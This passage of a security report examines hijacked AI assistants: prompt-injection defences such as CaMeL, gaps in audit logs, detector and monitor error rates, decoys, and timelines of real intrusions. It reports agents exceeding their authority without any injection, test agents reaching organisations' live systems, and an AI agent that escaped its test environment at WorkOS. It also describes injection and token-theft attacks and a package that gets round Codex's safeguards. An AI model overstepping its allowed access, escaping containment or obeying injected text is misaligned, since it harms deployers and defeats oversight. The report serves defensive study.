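| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now old models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that a current model makes CaMeL unnecessary. AgentDojo uses a fixed set of attacks, whereas real attackers can adapt. CaMeL protects even a strong model against attacks that are not in the test, because nothing in the email can change the plan.

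When each agent ran CaMeL separately, the few attacks that succeeded all exploited the handover between agents, where one agent's untrusted data became part of the next one's instructions. Multi-CaMeL passes instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and its interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. This resembles parameterised queries, which prevent SQL injection.

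#### What it costs

The main drawback is that the assistant finishes less of its work. In the *SecureClaw* comparison, CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 harmless tasks, and the rival completed 59. The rival's developers had to adapt CaMeL's published code to their test, which may have lowered its score. But CaMeL's other results are also poor. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), it completed 37.5% of runs on one group of tasks with its policies switched on, about half as many as the paper's new design.

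CaMeL lowers the success rate less with better models. On a separate test of multi-step professional work, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered the rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models. The researchers ran CaMeL without any policies, so these figures cover only the loss from separate planning. A deployer who also restricts where data may go should expect a larger drop.

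Some of this loss is unavoidable. If the office manager asks the assistant to "do what the cleaning firm's email asks", the plan depends on text that the planning model is not allowed to see. A strict policy cannot distinguish a legitimate request to pay the bill in an attached file from an attack, so somebody has to vouch for the file first, which brings back human approval. Willison's main worry about CaMeL is that people must write and maintain the policies, and that if these are too strict, users will face so many prompts that they agree to everything.

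CaMeL also takes a lot of computation to run. For a typical AgentDojo task, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as much text going into the models as with no defence, and 2.73 times as much coming out. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL much slower than simple filters.

Tags can also spread too widely, a problem that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls "label explosion". A summary of twenty emails inherits the tags of all twenty, even if it uses only one. A report based on several summaries inherits still more, until everything counts as untrusted and the tags no longer help anyone decide. *Sightline* (2026) presents a method that estimates which inputs influenced an output and drops the other tags. It removed more of the unnecessary tags than any of seven alternatives and kept the tags for almost all attacks. Because it relies on an estimate, it gives up some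 of the certainty that made CaMeL attractive.

#### Successors in 2026

Researchers have also extended the CaMeL design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. This is harder because the planning model has to prepare for screens it will never see. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the model write long plans with dozens of branches, such as what to do if a cookie notice appears. Their system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An outsider could not add steps to the plan but could sometimes influence which prepared branch the agent took. The policies that would normally catch this are hard to write for mouse clicks, because the same click may close a notice or delete a file.

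No organisation seems to have published results from running CaMeL or one of its successors on a live assistant, and the benchmarks may overstate how well such defences work. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested several kinds of defence on more open-ended tasks than AgentDojo's. The best of them, a specially trained model, completed about 80% of tasks on AgentDojo but 53% on the new test, and the share of successful attacks rose from 1.9% to 9%.

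For now, CaMeL looks most practical for assistants with a few well-described tools and predictable jobs, such as the appliance company's. It would stop a customer's letter from turning a delivery enquiry into a refund. An intruder with a stolen token could still get around it by using the token without the assistant. The cap of 20 records an hour would still apply if it is set in the database.

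## Why are these intrusions hard to detect?

A cap on the appliance company's records only slows a theft, so somebody still has to notice the intruder. Meta took 44 days to discover the Instagram password resets, and Cloudflare learned of the Drift theft from its suppliers after 11 days. Weak monitoring probably explains some of the delay, but a hijacked assistant also leaves few of the signs that security staff usually look for. The records that would explain its behaviour are often incomplete or held by another company.

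### An approved identity doing permitted things

Many security alarms respond to unusual events, such as a run of failed passwords, an unknown laptop, or an account trying to open a folder it has no right to. A hijacked assistant can avoid causing any of these because it signs in as itself or as its user and uses permissions that the deployer granted. If a line in the cleaning firm's email made the office manager's assistant forward the contract to a stranger, the mail system would record an ordinary message from her account, sent by software the company had approved.

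The Drift case supports this only in part, because a company checking its traffic could have noticed the intruder's unfamiliar internet addresses. Injected text leaves no such clue. In the bunq test, for example, the customer, the app and the assistant were all genuine. Stolen tokens should therefore be easier to spot than injected text, at least for a company that knows where its vendor's traffic comes from.

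### No malicious program on the laptop

Companies also rely on software that searches each computer for malicious programs. But an assistant usually runs on the vendor's servers, and an injected instruction is only text, so there may be no malicious program on the employee's laptop to find. The EchoLeak researchers needed only an email and Microsoft's own software for their attack.

*Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* (Drimel, 2026) describes a real example that the security company Check Point found. Haiou is a package for getting round the safeguards of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It also rewrites the instructions that the agent trusts, so that the agent keeps advertising another company's AI service. Check Point calls this "prompt adware" because prompts and configuration files change the agent's later behaviour without any conventional program code.

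Unwanted adverts are a fairly mild harm, and Haiou affects a coding agent rather than a company's assistant. Haiou also leaves an altered file on the computer, which a company could look for. An instruction in an email on the vendor's servers doesn't leave even that trace.

Some hijackings do involve ordinary malware. The Vercel intrusion may have begun with a password-stealing program, but the infected computer belonged to an employee of Context.ai, so scanning every machine at Vercel would not have found the malware.

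### The harm can lie in what the words mean

A supplier and a fraudster can send an accounts department the same sentence about new bank details. Whether the sentence is harmful depends on who wrote it and what the company wants its assistant to do with such messages. A tool that compares files with known malicious ones cannot determine either.

Even text that clearly tries to direct an AI agent may not come from a criminal. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud had been sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions. The company said this was a measure against abuse and that it would stop. A detector would have been right to flag those prompts, since no deployer wants its agent to hand over such data, but they were not evidence that criminals had broken into Alibaba's service.

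The earlier web study also supports this, because most of the instructions it found came from the site operators themselves. Even with a very good detector of injected instructions, a company could still have to work out whether each alarm came from an attack.

Missing a real injection is a worse mistake, and Microsoft's classifier failed to stop the EchoLeak email. Copilot's audit log records whether a detector found injected instructions in a file or email, and Microsoft documents a similar yes-or-no entry for messages in which a user tries to get round the model's safeguards. A "yes" is useful, but an investigator shouldn't rule out an injection because of a "no", which means only that the detector found nothing.

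### Logs that leave out the text

An investigator has to read a text to judge what it meant, but the standard log often doesn't contain it. According to Microsoft's current documentation, Copilot's audit record marks each message as a prompt or a reply but has no field for the wording. CIAOPS's *Copilot audit logs in Purview* (2026), a consultant's guide from June, confirms that administrators can see from the log that a conversation happened and which files it involved, but not what anyone wrote. Microsoft describes the same arrangement for Security Copilot, its assistant for security staff.

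Security teams often have even less information. *Investigating M365 Copilot Activity with Sentinel & Defender XDR* (Lepakshi, 2025), a post on Microsoft's security blog, describes the table they search when they suspect an intrusion. The table lists the time, the user, the application and agent names, and the type of action. It omits the prompt and the reply, along with Microsoft's findings about what kinds of sensitive information they contained.

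Microsoft deliberately leaves the wording of prompts out of the audit log. In *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365*, Soto compares this with email, where the log also omits the subject line and body. Otherwise, every administrator with access to the log could read the confidential things people type into prompts, and so could an intruder who took over an administrator's account. The choice is sensible, but it means that the person who notices an odd pattern may have no right to read the conversation behind it.

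The text of prompts and replies is usually stored elsewhere. Microsoft has one tool for reviewing AI conversations and another, eDiscovery, for collecting evidence in legal cases. Soto used eDiscovery to export complete prompts and replies, though this required special access rights and several steps. For assistants built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft says the review tool "attempts to retrieve" the text, and that some of the channels people use to reach an assistant are not logged at all. A deployer can also set the retention period for Copilot conversations to zero days. It may have good privacy reasons for this, but the setting could leave investigators without the text after an intrusion.

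Even a complete transcript can omit the outsider's instruction that steered the assistant. If the instruction was in the cleaning firm's email, the transcript contains only the office manager's innocent question and the assistant's reply. The audit record identifies the email, so an investigator can read it unless someone has deleted it. A web page is less reliable as evidence because its owner can change it the next day.

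According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*, on 17 August 2025 Microsoft fixed a defect that had left some Copilot file access out of the audit log, and reportedly chose not to notify customers. For events before that date, a missing log entry doesn't prove that nobody used Copilot to read a file.

### User, assistant or outsider?

If the log shows that the assistant sent the contract to an unfamiliar address, the manager may have asked for this, the assistant may have picked the wrong address, or an email may have contained instructions to send the file there. All three can leave the same entry in the mail system.

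In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied how far saved logs can settle such questions. They chose 64 actions, such as transfers, taken by agents in the simulated bank from AgentDojo, the test environment also used for CaMeL. For each action, they selected a value, typically the recipient's account number, and asked whether it appeared in the user's request, which earlier records contained it, and which of those records the agent had cited as its basis for acting. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna, served as investigators.

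When the log lacked the user's original request, the only justified answer to the question about it was that nobody could tell. Citations had the same problem. An agent might cite an input as "in-3", which identifies a document only if the log also records what "in-3" referred to. Yun and colleagues removed that record in 28 cases where it was needed. Sonnet still named a source in 26 of them, and 22 of those answers happened to be right.

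An investigator could not tell those 22 correct guesses from the four wrong ones using the log alone. When Yun and colleagues restored the links, Sonnet gave a correct and supported answer in 24 of the 28 cases. Luna made unsupported claims in 21 cases without the links and gave supported answers in 21 cases with them. A simple matching program did better than either model. It gave the right answer whenever the log supported one and otherwise declined to answer. A company that uses a language model to read its logs should ask which record supports each finding, because an answer that looks confident and correct may have no support.

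Even a good citation shows only what the agent reported using. Yun and colleagues note that it does not establish why the agent acted, and the 694 runs from which they took their cases show why this matters. Most of these runs were planned to include an injected instruction. Under fixed rules about what the user had authorised, 23 runs contained a violation and 394 did not, but the rules could not settle the other 277 (40%).

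In at least five of the 23 violations, no injected text had reached the agent. It exceeded its authority on its own, much as the coding agent at PocketOS did. An investigator who blamed an attacker for every unauthorised action would have been wrong about those cases.

Running the task again without the suspicious text may not reveal whether that text caused the violation. Yun and colleagues had only one case that qualified for this test. They ran it twice with the text and twice without, and the violation did not recur in any of the four runs, so they could not tell whether the text had mattered. One case is very little evidence, but real investigators will probably have the same problem because models do not always respond the same way twice. The study was small and used a simulated bank, and it does not show how often companies' real logs lack the links it removed.

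An action may also have more than one cause. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) gives the example of an agent that uses a tool to act on a reservation. A company policy explains why the agent chose that tool, but the reservation number came from a different part of the record. Similarly, if the office manager asks her assistant to pay the cleaning bill and a forged email supplies the account number, she caused the payment and the forger caused it to go to the wrong account. A log with a single "initiated by" field would show only the manager.

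### One question instead of dozens of opened files

An intruder in an employee's account has traditionally had to open folders with names such as "Finance" or "Legal" and search the mailbox for words like "password". Each step leaves a log entry, and a burst of such entries is a well-known warning sign. Varonis' *Your AI Assistant Is an Attacker's Favorite Recon Tool* (2026) argues that Copilot removes much of this activity, because the intruder can ask one question and get a summary of material from across the company's files and email. The logs may then show a single conversation instead of the dozens of separate file openings that a monitoring rule is set to detect.

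Varonis is right that the pattern changes, but it overstates how much evidence is lost. Microsoft's audit record for the conversation lists the files, emails and other items that Copilot accessed to answer the question. A detection rule that counts those items instead of records could still count forty, even though there is only one record. The weakness is largely in rules that companies wrote before they had an assistant, and companies can rewrite those rules. Varonis sells this kind of monitoring and gives no figures for how many intrusions the older rules miss.

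Even with better counting, a harder problem remains. Intruders and legitimate users both produce long lists of files, so the length of the list no longer separates them very well. Before Copilot, an employee who opened forty files in two minutes was doing something odd. Now a finance director who asks for a summary of the quarter may have the assistant read forty files within minutes, which is what the company bought it for.

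### Evidence in several companies' hands

The company that hosts a model has records of the model's inputs and outputs, but it may have no record of what the agent then did with its tools. A deployer that runs its own assistant on a hosted model can log the tool calls, and the connected service has its own log of which records someone read. After the Drift theft, for example, customers had to ask Salesforce for the exact queries.

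*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) uses the intrusion into Hugging Face to examine a severe form of this problem, in which an agent harms a stranger who does not know whose agent it is. Hugging Face contained the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed an anomaly in its own evaluation, but nobody knew whose agent it was until the two investigations connected.

This case also shows that a company can detect and stop an intrusion without knowing who is behind it. Chocron and colleagues accept that investigators can already trace individual incidents by combining several companies' records, but they think the main difficulty is how long this takes when there are many incidents.

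An organisation whose assistant is hijacked starts from a better position than Hugging Face did, because it knows which assistant acted and which vendor to call. With Copilot, Microsoft often holds the files and email as well as the conversation, so much of the evidence is in one place. Scattered evidence is a bigger problem for a company that connects one vendor's assistant to four other suppliers' systems, because its investigation then depends on what each supplier recorded, how long they keep the records, and how quickly they respond.

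Some failures on the vendor's side leave nothing in the deployer's records. The newsletter writer BagheeraAltered (2026), in *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them*, summarises an experiment by the security company Dragos. Between July and November 2026, Dragos sent popular AI services about two million prompts containing unique web links and decoy cloud keys. Outsiders later opened some of the links and used some of the keys. Dragos reported evidence that intruders had compromised providers and that companies on marketplaces for AI models had read customers' prompts without authorisation.

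The summary doesn't include the share of the two million prompts that leaked. But an ordinary customer whose prompts leaked this way would have had a log full of normal requests. Dragos discovered the leak because it had planted secrets that nobody else had reason to use.

### Ten hijacked sessions in a million

Even with complete records, hijackings are hard to find if they are rare. Suppose a company's assistant handles 1,000,000 sessions and outsiders hijack ten of them. A detector catches 95% of hijacked sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones (its false positive rate). These figures are invented because nobody seems to have published real ones for a live assistant.

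On average, the detector flags 9.5 of the ten hijacked sessions and about 10,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones, so only about 0.1% of its alarms are real. An analyst who spent ten minutes on each alarm would need about 1,670 hours, or roughly a working year, to check them all. In practice, the analyst would start dismissing alarms after a few days.

The calculation is easier to follow with odds. Before any alarm, the odds that a given session is hijacked are about 1 to 100,000. An alarm multiplies these odds by the detector's catch rate divided by its false positive rate:

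95% ÷ 1% = 95

This brings the odds to about 1 to 1,050. Improving the catch rate to 100% would raise the multiplier only from 95 to 100. Reducing the false positive rate to 0.01% would raise the multiplier to 9,500, and about 9% of alarms would then be real. When hijackings are this rare, a company gains far more from reducing false alarms than from catching the last few per cent of attacks.

A second signal can have a similar effect. Suppose it fires on 90% of hijacked sessions and 0.1% of harmless ones, so its multiplier is 900. If the company raises an alarm only when both this signal and the original 1% detector fire, and the two are independent, the combined multiplier is 85,500. About 46% of alarms are then real.

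| When the company raises an alarm | Hijacked sessions caught, out of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector fires (1% false positive rate) | 9.5 | about 10,000 | about 0.1% |
| The detector fires (0.01% false positive rate) | 9.5 | about 100 | about 9% |
| The 1% detector and the second signal both fire | 8.55 | about 10 | about 46% |

Requiring both signals means missing about one more hijacked session in ten, which most companies would probably accept in return for 19 alarms instead of 10,000.

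Independence is a strong assumption, though. It means that when the detector wrongly flags a harmless session, the second signal is no more likely than usual to fire on it. Real signals often react to the same things. Staff preparing to buy another company, for example, may ask the assistant to read unusual documents and to write to addresses it has never used. In the worst case, all of the second signal's 1,000 or so false alarms fall on sessions that the detector has already flagged. The share of alarms that are real then drops from 46% to less than 1%. A company can't work out the overlap from the two error rates alone, and would have to measure how often both signals fire on the same harmless session.

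The same arithmetic helps explain why a warning from outside is so valuable. Suppose a vendor tells the company that an intruder was active on one particular day, and that all ten hijacked sessions are among the 10,000 from that day. The original detector, with its 1% false positive rate, now produces about 100 false alarms instead of 10,000, and about 9% of its alarms are real, because it has far fewer harmless sessions to search through. Cloudflare was in a similar position after its suppliers warned it about Drift.

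### Stolen passwords and dishonest employees

Security teams could object that they have faced these problems for decades. A thief with an employee's password has an approved identity and may not need malware. A dishonest employee has an approved identity too, along with a company laptop and a plausible reason to open the files. Both are rare compared with harmless sessions, so false alarms can outnumber real detections, just as they can with hijacked assistants. Evidence about both is also often spread over several companies, and Chocron and colleagues concede that human attackers are just as hard to trace as agents.

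For broad hijacking, the objection is largely correct, since someone using a copied token is much like someone using a copied password.

Narrow hijacking can be harder to investigate than a stolen password or a dishonest employee. A company that suspects a stolen password can ask the account's owner whether she logged in on Sunday night, and her answer often settles it. When an email has steered the assistant, the owner was at her own desk, on her own laptop, and will truthfully say that she asked for a summary of the contract. A dishonest employee has a motive, and colleagues may have noticed something. In narrow hijacking, the only person involved inside the company did nothing wrong, and the outsider may never have had an account or touched a company system.

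Normal behaviour is also harder to define for an AI assistant than for an employee. An accounts clerk does much the same work every week, so a sudden interest in engineering drawings stands out. An assistant that serves a whole department through one shared account may read payroll files and, five minutes later, engineering drawings, so almost nothing it does is unusual for that account.

Defenders can have better evidence about an assistant than about a dishonest employee, whose thoughts nobody can record. Everything the model worked from was text that the deployer or vendor could have saved. With all of it, an investigator could read every word the model had in front of it before it sent the contract, including the stranger's email. This wouldn't prove which words led the model to send it, but it is more than any investigation of an employee can offer. The gaps in the standard logs are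 therefore more serious, because they leave out the one kind of evidence that is better for assistants than for people.

### Intrusions that the victims never noticed

On 15 October 2026 CERT-In, India's national cybersecurity agency, issued a critical advisory on AI agents. The New Indian Express' *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (2026) reports that AI companies had told CERT-In about agents that went beyond their assigned tasks during research and testing. The agents had reached the live systems of Indian organisations and read business records, some containing personal data. None of the organisations had detected this, and each case came to light because the AI company disclosed it after an internal review.

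Business Standard's *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (2026) says instead that "most" of the organisations were unaware. But Kanchwala's *AI Agents Have Accessed Indian Firms’ Systems & Sensitive Data Without Permission* also reports that none of them noticed, so the advisory probably said "none".

These intrusions were real, but the agents belonged to the AI companies that were testing them and no attacker was directing them, so they were not hijacked. They got in with passwords and connection settings that the organisations had left exposed in configuration files and public code, or through cloud accounts with overly broad rights. The advisory also describes criminals who ran their own AI agents against Indian companies, which is not hijacking either.

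The advisory supports the narrower point that software using a valid credential can read confidential records without anyone noticing. Rajesh Chhabra of the security company Acronis told Business Standard that such access sets off no security alarms, but this does not always hold. Hugging Face detected a test agent in its systems that also came from an AI company.

The Indian cases became public in an unusual way. We normally hear about a hijacking only if the deployer, a supplier, a researcher or a journalist discovers it. A short list of known cases therefore doesn't show that hijackings are rare, because many others may have gone undetected.

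The known detection delays are misleading for the same reason. They leave out intrusions that are still undetected, even if an intruder has been reading a company's records for two years. The delays at Meta and Cloudflare may therefore be shorter than is typical. Published cases probably also over-represent companies with good logs.

The AI companies found the Indian intrusions in their own records, which avoids the usual bias towards cases that victims notice. No victim in this sample detected the intrusion. But the sample is small and poorly described. Business Standard quotes the advisory as saying that the agents reached "several" organisations, and Kanchwala notes that CERT-In named neither the organisations nor the AI companies.

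Estimating how many hijacked assistants go unnoticed would require a record of hijackings that doesn't depend on the deployer spotting them. Attackers have that information but don't publish it. Vendors might be able to get part of it by searching many customers' records for a known attack, then asking how many of the affected customers had noticed it, but no vendor seems to have published such a count.

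## What monitoring would catch a hijacked assistant?

If the office manager's assistant sends the cleaning contract to a stranger, somebody has to work out afterwards who asked for it, what the assistant had read and where the contract went. They can do so only if the company's systems recorded these things at the time. For a single session, the company needs these records:

| What to record | What it would contain here |
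|---|---|
| The user and the request | The office manager, who asked for a summary of the cleaning contract |
| The assistant's own identity | The company's office assistant, with the version of its model |
| The content retrieved and its provenance | Three contract clauses from the company's files and two emails from outside |
| Each tool call with its arguments | "Send email", with the recipient's address and the name of the attached file |
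| The permission used | Sending mail from the manager's account |
| The result | The mail system accepted the message |
| Any data sent out | The whole contract, to an address the company had never written to |

In this case the provenance entry matters most, because it traces the assistant's action back to a stranger's email. Zenity's *AI Incident Response*, a guide for security teams, lists similar evidence to keep and adds the decision of any safeguard that checked the content. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies also want a record of every change to an agent's identity or permissions. They warn that such logs grow long and repetitive, which makes useful signals harder to find.

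### Why the connected system needs its own log

Monitoring needs records other than the assistant's own log. An intruder who uses a stolen token never runs the assistant, so its log stays empty while the customer database is being copied. An assistant that can write to its own log might also alter it, so the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want agents to have no write access to logs. They also point out that a tool may operate outside what the agent's monitoring covers. The assistant's log may then contain the request to send an email but not what the mail system did with it.

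The deployer can also compare the assistant's log with a separate log from the customer database. If the database records a read under the assistant's account and the assistant's log has no matching tool call, somebody else is probably using the assistant's token. This check requires no judgement about what behaviour is normal, but both logs must record the same identifier for each call. With a hosted assistant, the vendor may hold one of the logs, so the deployer would have to ask for access before signing the contract.

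### Classifiers that inspect text

Many deployers start with a classifier that reads each email, file or web page before the model does and scores it for injected instructions. It is easy to add because the assistant doesn't have to change.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 such classifiers on the kind of text that agents read. To get outputs that were certain to be harmless, Liu reran the correct tool calls for harmless tasks in two simulated environments, AgentDojo and a customer service test called τ-bench, without any model. Liu then planted published attack texts in the data, ran the same calls again, and counted an output as injected if it had changed.

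When each classifier was set to flag 1% of harmless outputs, the best, from Horizon-Labs, caught 82.2% of the AgentDojo injections and the worst caught 0.5%. Results on one test were a poor guide to results on another. PIGuard caught 95.1% of injections in BIPIA, an older collection of emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% in AgentDojo. In 2025 Mozilla.ai had concluded from BIPIA's email and table tasks that PIGuard detected indirect injection effectively. Liu found 1,116 BIPIA inputs in PIGuard's training data, so its high score came from material very similar to that data.

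At their default settings, some classifiers would have made an assistant almost unusable. PIGuard and a classifier from ProtectAI each flagged about 30% of harmless AgentDojo outputs. Blocking everything they flagged would have stopped 60% and 69% of the tasks, respectively. PIGuard classified a tool's reply confirming a password update as an attack, with complete confidence.

Even a 1% false alarm rate would interrupt between 3% and 4% of harmless AgentDojo tasks, if false alarms were independent. The rate applies to each output, and the tasks had about 3.5 outputs each.

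Classifiers that raised many false alarms in one simulated environment tended to raise many in the other, whereas detection rates carried over much less reliably. A deployer can measure false alarms on its own traffic without staging an attack, by running the classifier over a sample of ordinary emails and files that someone has checked.

Classifiers have few signals for detecting harmful text that looks ordinary, such as a fraudster's note about new bank details. They also miss attacks that use stolen tokens, because these involve no injected text.

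### Comparing actions with the user's request

A monitor can instead check whether the assistant's actions serve the request. If the manager asked for a summary, an email to a stranger is suspicious no matter how the outsider phrased the instruction.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor of this kind released by Meta. AlignmentCheck gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and the model judges whether the latest step serves an aim that did not come from the user. In their test, the monitor received the name and arguments of each tool call but not the tool's output, so it never read the email or web page that contained the attack.

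The test used recorded AgentDojo sessions, 2,294 hijacked and 392 harmless. With the open model Llama 3.3, the monitor flagged 90.0% of the hijacked sessions and 17.3% of the harmless ones. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 88.3% and 3.8%. The Sonnet version caught slightly fewer attacks but is far better in practice because it raises fewer false alarms. If one session in 50 were hijacked, about one alarm in three would be real with Sonnet and one in ten with Llama.

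A rate of one in 50 is probably much too high for most companies. At the rate of ten in a million used in the earlier calculation, only about one in 4,300 of the Sonnet version's alarms would be real.

The results also depended on the test sessions. On AgentDrift, a larger set of artificial sessions, the Sonnet version flagged 31.3% of the harmless ones. AgentDrift includes harmless sessions designed to be hard to tell from attacks, and a real company may have many such sessions too. The better results on AgentDojo may overstate AlignmentCheck's performance, because Meta had already evaluated it on that set.

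This method works poorly when the action is right and only a detail is wrong. When the manager's assistant pays the cleaning bill to an account number from a forged email, the payment itself is what she asked for, and a monitor with access only to the tool call cannot trace where the number came from. The method is also unreliable for vague requests such as "deal with my inbox", which could justify almost anything. It cannot be used when an intruder acts with a stolen token, because there is no user request to compare with the intruder's actions.

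Abbasi and colleagues scored completed sessions. The same check could run before each tool call and prevent harm, but they did not measure how well it would do that.

### Baselines of normal behaviour

Other detectors learn how an assistant normally works, including which tools it uses, in what order and how often, much as banks monitor card payments. Abbasi and colleagues trained several such detectors on both harmless and hijacked sessions from AgentDrift, which gave them more to learn from than a company's normal traffic alone.

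A model that read the sequence of tool calls caught 68.2% of hijacked sessions and wrongly flagged 4.5% of harmless ones. A simpler statistical model caught 77.1% of hijacked sessions but wrongly flagged 19.2% of harmless ones. If one session in 50 were hijacked, the simpler model would raise about 12 false alarms for every hijacked session it caught.

These detectors worked poorly on unfamiliar tools and data. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names, to simulate new tools, the sequence model's false positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. Training it with some tool names randomly hidden kept the rate at 7% or lower. None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo, where the simpler model flagged 22.4% of harmless sessions and 22.5% of hijacked ones.

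A deployer that connects a new integration should therefore expect to retrain its baseline, and should check the alarm threshold on its own sessions first. A baseline is also poorly suited to detecting a delayed attack through stored memory, which, according to Chu, may look normal both when the text is planted and when it takes effect.

Baselines should work better for stolen tokens, because ordinary software tends to connect from the same few addresses and identify itself the same way each time. Larsen and colleagues listed the client programs the Drift intruder used, along with many addresses belonging to Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from and that a sales chatbot has no obvious reason to use.

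The table lists the main results. Text classifiers assessed single outputs, while the other detectors assessed whole sessions, so the two groups' false positive rates are not directly comparable.

| Detector | Method | Tested on | Attacks caught | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | Reads text | AgentDojo outputs | 82.2% | 1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | Reads text | AgentDojo outputs | 69.4% | 1% |
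| PIGuard | Reads text | AgentDojo outputs | 2.1% | 1% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Compares actions with request | AgentDojo sessions | 88.3% | 3.8% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | Compares actions with request | AgentDojo sessions | 90.0% | 17.3% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Compares actions with request | AgentDrift sessions | 87.4% | 31.3% |
| Sequence model | Learns patterns of tool use | AgentDrift sessions | 68.2% | 4.5% |

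All these tests used fixed sets of attacks, but determined attackers have defeated published detectors. Untrusted text can also mislead a monitor that reads it.

Few other published figures would help a deployer choose. Abbasi and colleagues looked at eleven evaluations of similar detectors and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. None of the eleven varied that share to measure how detectors perform when attacks are rare.

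Combining detectors helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. The two versions of AlignmentCheck agreed on most sessions, partly because both were often right, so running the same check on a second model probably helps less than adding a different kind of detector. A text classifier and an action monitor may combine better because they use different evidence, but neither evaluation measured how often both wrongly flag the same session.

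### Alerts on outgoing data

A company can also monitor the data that leaves its systems. An alert might go off when the assistant sends a confidential file to a new address, or when an answer makes the user's browser contact an unfamiliar server. Zenity advises checking the destination system's log to confirm that the data left, and matching the data to its source.

Such alerts are valuable because they do not depend on how the intruder got in. But new suppliers and customers also have new addresses, so a sales department would set off frequent false alarms. The alerts also fire after the message has gone, so they can only limit the harm that follows. And they miss harm that stays inside the company, such as a changed phone number on a customer's account.

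### Decoy records

A decoy is a record that no legitimate task should touch, so any contact with it is suspicious. Dragos's decoy cloud keys worked this way. *PHANTOM* (2026), a paper on generating decoys, lists four established kinds: fake user accounts, files, database records and credentials.

Suppose the appliance company adds 200 invented customers as decoys to its 40,000 real ones. An intruder who reads 480 records at random in a day has about a 91% chance of touching at least one decoy. With only 20 decoys, the chance falls to about 21%. Decoys are good at catching bulk theft, but an intruder who looks up only one particular customer's address will almost certainly not touch a decoy.

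The rule that any contact with a decoy is suspicious is also less reliable for an assistant. A program that opens one customer's order should never open an invented customer's record, but an assistant that searches widely may retrieve a decoy file while answering a harmless question. The company could keep decoys out of ordinary searches and reports, or raise the alarm only when someone tries to use or send one.

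*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes a design that puts fake credentials in the text the model can see and keeps the real ones in a separate store. If a fake credential appears in the model's answer, something has gone wrong. The paper doesn't cover credentials passed inside tool calls, which is how agents often use them, so a deployer would have to check tool calls as well.

There is little evidence on how well decoys work overall. *Optional Traps* (2026), which studies decoys against attackers' own AI agents, notes that few studies compare a system with decoys to an equally well-protected system without them.

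### Fixed rules on sensitive changes

The company can list some actions that should never happen, such as sending a password reset link to an address that isn't on file, giving an assistant a new permission without an administrator's approval, or changing a supplier's bank details without a phone call. The Digital Transformation Agency, which sets technology policy for Australia's government, gives the example of an agent that must not delete emails or audit logs, and wants close monitoring to confirm that such an agent keeps to its limits.

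A good rule of this kind raises very few false alarms, and an outsider's wording cannot affect it. But somebody has to think of the rule in advance, and the company has to enforce it in more than one place so that it still works if the code in one of them fails.

### What might have caught the earlier cases?

The next table applies these methods to three cases from earlier in the report. The Instagram and Drift attacks were real, while EchoLeak was a researchers' demonstration. The signals and timings are inferred from the published accounts, and nobody has tested whether these alarms would have worked.

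| Case | Record needed | Signal that might have appeared | How early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram account recovery (2026) | The address each reset link went to, next to the address on the account | A link sent to an address not on the account | 17 April by Meta's dating, 44 days before it discovered the breach |
| Drift (2025) | Salesforce's log of Drift's sign-ins and queries | A sign-in from an unfamiliar address or client program, then a large export | At Cloudflare, 12 August: five days before the intruder copied the support cases |
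| EchoLeak (2025) | The items Copilot read for an answer, and the servers the answer contacted | An answer based on both an outsider's email and internal files, followed by contact with an unfamiliar server | Within moments, but probably after the data had left |

The Instagram case looks the easiest to catch. No links should have gone to unmatched addresses, so a single one would have justified an alarm. The alarm would need to compare the addresses separately from the check that failed.

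In the Drift case, a customer would have needed to know in advance which addresses the chatbot normally used, and someone would have had to read the alert within five days. At a company where the intruder exported data on the first visit, the alert would have come at about the same time as the theft.

Monitoring would have helped least with EchoLeak, because one answer was enough to leak the data. An alarm might have prevented a second leak, but only blocking the outside server would have prevented the first.

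All three look simpler in hindsight than they were, because we now know which signal to look for. A company in August 2025 would have had to pick it out from hundreds of other possible alerts.

### WorkOS: five days of access, one day of bulk copying

The timeline of the October 2026 intrusion at WorkOS is useful, although the target was an internal sales tool, not an AI assistant. The intruder was a researcher's AI agent that had escaped from its test environment.

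WorkOS dates the first confirmed access to 25 October. The agent retrieved records in bulk on 30 October, and the company noticed that day, after the retrieval had ended. An employee, apparently not prompted by an automatic alarm, saw unusually high usage of one of the systems connected to the tool, and the company traced the queries back from there.

Volume alerts are meant to catch bulk retrieval like this, and an automatic one might have gone off during the copying. A limit on the rate of requests would have given the company more time to react. The first sign came from a connected system, which is a reason for those systems to keep their own records.

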